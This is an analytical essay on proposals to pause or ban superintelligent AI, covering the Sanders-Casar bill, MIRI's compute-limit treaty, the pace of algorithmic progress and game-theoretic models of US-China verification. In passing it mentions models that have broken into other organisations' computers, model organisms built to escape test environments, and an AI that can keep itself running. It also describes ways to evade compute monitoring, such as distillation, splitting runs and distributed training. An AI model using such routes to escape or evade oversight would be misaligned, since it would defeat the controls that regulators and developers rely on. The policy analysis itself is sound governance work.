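The last row is the strangest. If users discovered during the pause that a popular chatbot was helping people commit crimes, its developer could withdraw it or put a filter around it, but could not train the behaviour away. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they presumably don't intend to forbid repairs permanently, but the department would have to be set up before it could supervise any.

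Researchers could still do a lot with models below the limit. MIRI's drafters estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below 10²⁵, and both models are far more capable than the ones Chen and colleagues' agents worked on. A university group might hardly notice the pause, which would mainly affect researchers inside the companies. They have the newest models and the best chance of finding failures that weaker models don't have.

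The precursor clause could be a bigger obstacle, because it might outlaw the researchers' tools. Chen and colleagues' agents did work that looks very much like automating AI research and development. A prosecutor could argue that Opus 4.8, which powered the agents, has the first forbidden trait, and that merely possessing the model is illegal. Alignment researchers also deliberately build models that misbehave, called model organisms, and one built to break out of its test environment and attack other computers might have a forbidden trait.

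The recklessness standard makes this worse. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An alignment researcher who trains a model to hack so that colleagues can study it knows the risk. The researcher could argue that it was justified, but few people would risk 20 years in prison on that argument. Scher expects fear of punishment to discourage forbidden research, but under a vague law the same fear would also discourage research that legislators want.

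Better drafting could solve much of this problem. Congress could let approved laboratories retrain existing covered models if they registered each experiment in advance, worked in a secure facility and did not release the result. Inspectors could then test the model and investigate any large rise in general capability, which is close to another mechanism in Scher's catalogue. Congress would have to permit model organisms separately under the precursor clause. Some developers would no doubt learn about capability from these experiments, but that seems acceptable because a pause that banned them would prevent some of the most useful work alignment researchers could do with the extra time.

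### Sponsors and critics

The sponsors think the danger is too urgent to wait for a perfect definition. Companies admit they are building technology they may not be able to control, and their models have already broken into other organisations' computers. According to MeriTalk, Sanders' office said in early September that the companies had promised to pause if their systems became too dangerous but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. This was a little unfair, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some training by then. But the sponsors don't want companies to decide for themselves when to resume, as those two did.

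Some employees of the companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, says the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

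Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they might do, before they have caused any harm. It points out that the sponsors themselves have said today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If so, the bill would ban products already in use. One could argue about whether the doubling METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly accelerate", but "automate" has no qualifier like "greatly".

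The sponsors have a fair case for punishing people before any harm occurs. Making an unlicensed nuclear weapon is a crime even if the weapon never explodes, and the sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to the penalties for that crime. If a superintelligent system could permanently disempower humanity, a law that applied only after the harm would be useless. It is harder to justify covering current systems. Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI, so he may want it to cover some of them. But possession is a very broad offence, and supporters of a ban have told the public that people could keep their chatbots. The sponsors ought to specify which current models would become illegal.

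The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, objected to the bill on the day of its announcement, about three weeks before the sponsors introduced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but is open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023.

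The bill as introduced only partly meets his objection. It makes international agreements against superintelligence U.S. policy, but Americans would have to obey the ban whether or not any other country signed. The pause is temporary, but the prohibition on superintelligence has no end date. If researchers found a reliable way to align a superintelligent system, building it would still be a crime until Congress changed the law. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, is meant to last until people can develop superintelligence safely. A supporter of the American bill could reasonably reply that Congress should have to vote on something so important.

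Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's prospects have improved since Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. But both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless someone reintroduces them. Trump can also veto the bill if it passes, and he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

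### A ban on self-improvement

Casar's alternative is what he calls a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Reason reports that he described it on a podcast as a priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. The larger bill doesn't clarify much, because it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

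The advantage of a narrow ban is that officials would need to know only whether a person or a machine does the research, not what the research is for. The difficulty is deciding how much of the research a machine must do for the ban to apply. Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Under that definition, the ban would not cover Anthropic's current work, since METR found that the company's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. A company could also stay within the law indefinitely by having an employee approve each step. The larger bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" might already cover Anthropic. Congress would have to choose a standard between the two, such as a limit on the computing power AI agents may use for training experiments without a person reviewing each one.

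The law would then again have to distinguish capability research from alignment research. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to make its stronger successor, Opus 4.8, better aligned. A flat ban on self-improvement would forbid this, along with the cheap automated research that could make a pause productive. An exemption for alignment, however, would let companies argue that their agents were working on alignment. Congress could reduce the problem by letting agents experiment freely on small models and requiring a licence for anything that would train a frontier model. But half the innovations Barnett examined came from small experiments, so this would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

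In Britain, the nonprofit ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the draft would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and commit the country to a first step towards leading talks on an international agreement. Monitoring precursors is more promising than banning them, because officials could learn which research was dangerous before making it a crime. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

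## How would compute limits that tighten over time work?

Officials can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, and estimate the number before the run starts, even if they cannot reliably tell capability research from alignment research. MIRI, which proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss any danger that nobody thought to test for. Compute is an indirect measure of danger, but a developer determines most of it before training by choosing the size of the model and the amount of training text.

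Compute also comes from physical hardware that governments can find. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier proposal for an international moratorium, notes that methods and data may change but every AI system will need computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips that supply it, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. MIRI's drafters think that a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

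### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the estimate is

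6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's estimate is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who counted all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high, so it helps to know how a model uses its parameters, as well as how many it has.

The inspector can check the answer against the hardware. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, a thousand H100s would need about 96 days for this run. If a company declared the run and then kept a thousand H100s busy for a year, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips were being used for.

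### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored, and allowed only with approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Before a monitored run, the developer would report the code, the data and the estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research. The treaty's technical body could examine copies of the model during training and order a halt. It could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

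By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could go on using these, but the separate limit on further training is meant to prevent large upgrades to them. That limit still allows a fair amount of alignment research. By the rule of thumb, 10²² FLOP is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 on about 45 billion more tokens. Someone with a new remedy for deception could test it on a fairly strong model without asking permission, if the treaty's research restrictions allowed the method. The pause in the American bill, by contrast, would forbid any retraining of a covered model.

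The other half of the scheme concerns chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and chips whose use they couldn't verify would have to be switched off. (How rival states would check one another is a harder problem.)

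The limit of 16 chips is meant to slow down forbidden runs on unmonitored clusters, but it would not prevent them. If the chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their rated speed, and achieve half of that speed, they need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

### Who lowers the limit?

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. It would ban systems above that limit and have governments regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Developers between the two thresholds would have to show that they had safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so adopting it today would outlaw many existing chatbots. The draft is otherwise looser than MIRI's, with no fixed limit on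 unmonitored clusters and no restrictions on algorithm research.

It also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that almost none of the operations in its largest run count. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

The two drafts appeared two years apart. If methods improve threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, so the same limit had become nine times as permissive.

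Miotti expected this and provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can change the thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto the change. The body's director can make an urgent change alone, but it lasts 30 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a standing panel of experts who would use broad capability tests. If a new model matched an old one's scores with a third of the compute, the panel would have grounds to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level. They want a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

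Al Ramiah and colleagues don't propose their own limits, but they mention two figures that often appear in proposals, 10²⁵ FLOP and a cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100s would provide that speed, which is over 6,000 times MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters. They focus more on hardware, and suggest chips that count their own operations and stop at a set limit. They acknowledge that some of this technology isn't ready.

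None of these proposals lowers the limit on a fixed schedule, which is what the LessWrong proposer seems to have had in mind. Each reduction would need a new decision, and companies with models just under the limit would lobby against it. A schedule would avoid this repeated lobbying, but its drafters would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. One compromise is a limit that falls every year unless the members agree to stop it.

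### The arithmetic of a falling cap

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁴ / *g*ⁿ after *n* years to keep capability from rising.

| | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction over five years | 243-fold | 7,776-fold |
| Cap after five years | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Time for the largest legal run on one H100 at 40% use | About 120 days | Just under 4 days |

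At the start, the largest legal run would take the same chip 80 years.

Lowering the compute cap has no effect on machines that nobody inspects. Under MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only three days for one of 4.1 × 10²¹. To keep prohibited runs equally slow, regulators would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters in proportion to the cap. At *g* = 3, that limit would fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to a single chip after two and a half.

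An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI, so the limit would reach home computers a year or two later. MIRI's drafters aren't sure that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Better chips would add to the problem, because computing performance per dollar has been rising by about 30% a year. At that rate, the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $135,000 in 2030. The drafters would therefore restrict research on faster AI chips too.

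A compute limit therefore buys a finite amount of time. Let *D* be the compute that a dangerous system would take with today's methods, and let *U* be what an unmonitored cluster can do in a year. Somebody could train the system in secret after about

ln(*D*/*U*) / ln *g* years.

Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If *D* is 10²⁸, an invented figure, the limit holds for about 9 years at *g* = 3 and 5.5 years at *g* = 6. In the earlier worked example, having 9 years instead of 3 would raise the chance that alignment succeeds from 24% to 48%, and 5.5 years would raise it to 37%. These large gains assume that everything else about the law works. The pace of algorithmic progress matters far more than the exact value of *D*, since making *D* ten times larger adds only about two years at *g* = 3.

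### Why estimates of progress disagree

The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 4 to 8. One version of its estimate tracks the most capable models and the other tracks those with the best algorithms, both using two generations of Meta's Llama models as a yardstick. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and one runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 10. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, the largest legal run after five years would take one H100 about three seconds, so no compute limit could work for long at that rate.

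One reason for the spread is that researchers have to decide how much of a model's improvement to credit to compute. Suppose a model's capability score is *k* × ln(compute) + *b*, where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of

*g* = e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

The models in one Llama generation differ mainly in size, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of *k*. For the first generation, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts *k* at 0.18 and Δ*b* at 0.30, which gives a *g* of about 5. A modest change in the estimated value of compute can greatly change the estimate of algorithmic progress. If *k* were half as large, the same improvement would give a *g* of 28.

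Progress may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

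They found much of the rest by comparing models of different sizes. Almost all modern language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and many earlier ones used a design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

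Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the move to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training text. The total averages about 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.5-fold for the original 22,000-fold figure. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models are long extrapolations.

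### Would a limit slow the progress it has to match?

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap would itself help hold *g* down. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and an invention that helps more at larger scales looks better each time the budget grows. Some of the progress that researchers attributed to a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from applying an old one in larger runs. Stopping the growth in budgets would stop that part of the progress. The cap might also not have to fall as fast as frontier estimates suggest, because the best algorithms save less compute in smaller runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the same possibility but lacks the data to test it.

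However, inventing these methods takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing power used in the experiments behind 36 techniques. As mentioned earlier, about half needed no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked with a few short trials.

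The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilization could do in 28 hours. After five years at *g* = 6, the cap would still be three times that amount. A team working under that cap could have invented the transformer, although it would have seen only part of the benefit. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

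He also gives reasons why they might do more in future. The compute used to develop new techniques was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, a typical new technique would take 10²⁴ FLOP and around a thousand H100s, far more than an unmonitored cluster could provide. His figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed the techniques at scale. But researchers short of compute would waste less of it, and might look for methods suited to small machines.

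A research ban could reduce *g* further. A *g* of 3 would become 3^0.316, or about 1.4, if the ban cut research effort to 10% of its previous level (the upper end of Scher's guess) and progress depended on the square root of effort. The cap would then have to fall about 6-fold over five years instead of 243-fold. In the example with *D* = 10²⁸, the limit would hold for 29 years instead of 9, which would raise the chance of success in the worked example to about 73%.

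This is the strongest argument for the research ban, the unpopular half of the package. In this example, a compute limit becomes ineffective within a decade without a ban, but could last 29 years with a moderately effective one. That estimate depends on Scher's guess, which automated research could invalidate.

### What training compute leaves out

For years, reinforcement learning took far less compute than the training on text that precedes it, so two models trained with equal total compute can differ a good deal in ability. MIRI's drafters count reinforcement learning as training and apply the limit of 10²³ FLOP when someone uses it to improve an existing model. As worded, that limit applies to each run, so inspectors would have to notice if a developer divided a large upgrade into several smaller ones.

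A model can also improve without training if it uses more compute on each question. MIRI's scheme lets people run existing models, so it doesn't limit this use of compute. Barnett thinks the gap may be tolerable if using a dangerous amount of compute this way would require a large cluster, because inspectors would already be watching those. If a smaller cluster were enough, governments would have to monitor what people do with AI systems, which is much more intrusive than monitoring who trains them.

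Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output, is harder to deal with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that it lets smaller models perform comparably to larger ones. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 billion tokens of worked solutions and somebody trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, the training would take 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹, or 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which MIRI's draft would allow without a report. The small model would benefit from DeepSeek-V3's training, which took almost 800 times as much compute. A regulator could count some of that compute towards the small model's total, but only if it knew where the training text came from. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the training data only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

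Training can also be spread across many sites. If splitting the work did not reduce efficiency, eight clusters of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, using chips worth about $4 million. This would be illegal under MIRI's draft, which treats chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster, but each site would look like an ordinary university laboratory. Slow connections between sites do reduce efficiency, however, and the draft restricts research on overcoming this. It also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it. If these measures failed, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size further or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

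### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should, and he judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need much less training compute; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can keep itself running |
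| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; better distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of world power |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

Published algorithms and dangerous models are both on the almost impossible list, because nobody can make people forget an algorithm and a model's owner can't prove that it is gone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to convince a rival government. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few, so once such a model exists, inspectors would have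 to watch far smaller clusters than MIRI's scheme requires.

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is broad enough to include models that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful system, and models that somebody could modify to do so. METR's finding that AI accounts for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic raises the question of whether such a model already exists. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, which is some reassurance. But if one of today's models does meet the definition, a limit on training is no longer enough by itself.

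To support his title, he points out that smuggling and legal sales are spreading chips to more countries, and that companies keep publishing methods for distributed training and are racing to automate AI research. He gives no date by which the window will close and no probability that it will, and says nobody can currently recognise the point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible if acting early requires little sacrifice, but the argument alone would have been as good in 2020 and will be as good in 2035, so a legislature can't use it to decide how much to sacrifice now.

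Barnett's recommendations, however, are fairly modest. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and pay for research on monitoring. He also wants them to require developers to disclose progress in automating AI research, and to encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. A chip that stops working unless it reports its location would be unpopular with people who care about privacy and with customers who don't trust the government receiving the reports. Still, governments would need much the same equipment to slow AI development or require particular safety methods as to stop development, so legislators could support building the equipment without having decided on a ban.

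## Would other countries carry on, and could they be caught?

If one country bans capability research, developers elsewhere can continue it. The ban may then do more to change who builds the first dangerous system than to delay it, and the new leader may care less about alignment than the old one did. American officials make a version of this objection. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump's version, which Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, is that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

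The objection that other countries would carry on applies most directly to a country that stops alone. An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two leading countries, and a treaty that nearly every state joined would leave few places where the research could continue. But under either, governments would have to find out whether the others were cheating.

### One country stops alone

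Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts Chinese models about seven months behind. Trump claims a lead of at least a year and perhaps two, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

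follower's progress per month = own research + *δ* × remaining gap,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning. As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn.

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, and each month it gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2% of the remaining gap by learning. It catches up in 12 months, rather than the six it would take at its initial rate of 16.6 points a month, because it gains less from learning as the gap narrows. It gains 10 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and little more than 3.4 near the end.

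Gan's main scenario also has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, although research speeds up over time. Learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If that is right, an American halt would slow Chinese developers too, which weakens the objection. But Gan calculated the 81% to fit the six and 12 months, which came from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and nobody has measured it. In the simplified version, an eight-month lead with the same catch-up time would lower the share to 58%.

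Gan also estimates the chance of a global catastrophe, assuming a 75% risk if one country develops AI alone at full speed. The results depend on what happens once the first country reaches the final stage, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That country might use its AI to end the danger from the other country's systems, or the other country might continue to the same stage.

| | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
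|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Safety research continues during these pauses. In the first column, a 12-month pause by both countries would leave a risk of 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% from the leader pausing alone. On these assumptions, the main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer than a year without the follower taking the lead. The second column is much less encouraging, and supporters of a lone pause would have to explain why the follower's systems would stop being dangerous once the leader had finished.

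Some domestic rules are worse than no rule. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk from its own systems reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk from those systems alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower keeps racing. Most of the delay comes late, when the follower can catch up and build equally dangerous systems. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader always uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, the global risk is 41%.

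A country that stops alone could also try to slow the follower. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, perhaps through better laboratory security, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Chip restrictions are meant to slow the follower's own research, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department limited China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Measures that make it safer to pause alone may therefore make an agreement harder to negotiate.

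### The United States and China agree

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each would do best by secretly continuing while the other kept its word. Gan models this temptation as a game in which each outcome has a value to each country.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It secretly continues and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
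| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by continuing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, though both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover a breach in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Let *q* be the chance of a timely discovery. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

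3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* has to be at least 32%.

A discovery is timely if it comes before the follower has caught up. If inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find one within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months, so *m* has to be about 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but the risk of earlier discovery is enough to deter a country from starting one.

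Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend up to 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that is enough for a discovery rate of 0.056 per month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. The agreement can therefore hold only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret programme that begins later starts from the same capability but progresses faster.

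| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth, so both countries would refuse to pay for it. In effect, the agreement fails because a compute overhang builds up while it is in force.

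Gan finds two ways to make the agreement last longer. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it can hold until month 31.8. The game then stops applying, rather than the agreement failing, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and the leader would restart on schedule before a follower who cheated that late could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can begin. Without either improvement, a two-month delay between discovering a breach and restarting would make the agreement break down at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

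Even when the agreement can hold, it may not, because each country's best choice is still to race if it expects the other to.

### How far to trust the dates

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint whose sole author, Gan, is an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output. Gan says the national values and monitoring costs are illustrations, not estimates, and changing them can change the answer completely.

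The game sets the risk of catastrophe at 40% for a race and 10% for a mutual pause, while the simulations behind it give 80% and 2.3%. With the simulated risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a leader who discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting, and the follower would know it. If full-speed development carries a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the agreement lasts about three days, because the benefit of avoiding a race no longer justifies the monitoring.

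The model also assumes that the follower depends heavily on the leader. If the follower is still six months behind but has equal computing power and learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement therefore can't start at Gan's price for monitoring, though it could at half that price.

A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it may be too low for a real government, because a country that cheats anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. By the same formulas, an initial 90% chance of discovery would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. A defence ministry that insisted on 90% from the start would therefore reject the agreement.

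It is also unclear why it would be so harmful for the follower to overtake the leader. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. Such cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons.

The most useful result is that the same visible lead gives less time to respond as chips accumulate. This held in every variation Gan tried that left any time to respond, but it depends on growth in computing power, which is an assumption of the model. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove the cause, but it would be a much greater sacrifice because hospitals and film studios want new chips too.

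### What inspectors could detect

Gan's model is based on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train AI models only in audited clusters. In Gan's model, inspectors discover breaches at some average rate and never raise a false alarm, but Gan leaves open how well real inspectors would do.

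Chip tracking compares the number of chips that factories have made with the number that owners have declared. It can show that some are missing, but not where they are or what they are being used for. The count also has to be very accurate. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. At 40% of their rated speed, the missing 10,000 could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than 100 times the limit on a single training run in MIRI's draft treaty.

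Inspectors at a declared site can check that the chips are there. To find out whether the site is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, inspectors also need records of the work, which they can compare with the computing power used. A large unexplained difference would justify a closer look.

Large undeclared sites are easier to detect than small ones, as MIRI's drafters noted, and new sites take time to build. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Anyone who noticed the construction early would have some months before the site could train a model.

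To enforce a treaty, a government has to collect information, judge how much a violation matters, and respond in time. An American assessment of START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, separately covered the government's ability to do each. Timing would be especially difficult for AI, because detection that is fast enough at first can later be too slow. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would be in time at the start of Gan's pause but too late a year into it, when the follower needs only 8.6 months.

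Inspection also reveals things governments want to hide. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan's estimate of what monitoring would take counts only resources, so it leaves out the harm from exposing secrets. That harm could be large, since the same data centre may hold a company's trade secrets and run military software. After meeting Xi in September, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News.

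Some researchers have proposed that signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop a violator by withholding its key. Finke hopes somebody will build such a system but assumes that nobody has. Without one, a country's main reason to comply is that cheating would damage its reputation, which may not matter much if it expects to gain control of the world's most powerful technology by cheating.

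*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, asks for verification tools. Gan's example gives a good reason to develop them before negotiations begin. In it, halving the assumed price of monitoring keeps an agreement going almost to the end of a three-year pause, and doubling the price prevents the agreement from starting.

### Nearly every state joins

If only two countries signed, a third could become the new leader. Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries, which would leave out some states that have much less ability to build frontier AI, but enough to matter. Finke worries that one of these states could obtain the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begin building a data centre. The signatories would then need time to stay ahead or to persuade that state to stop.

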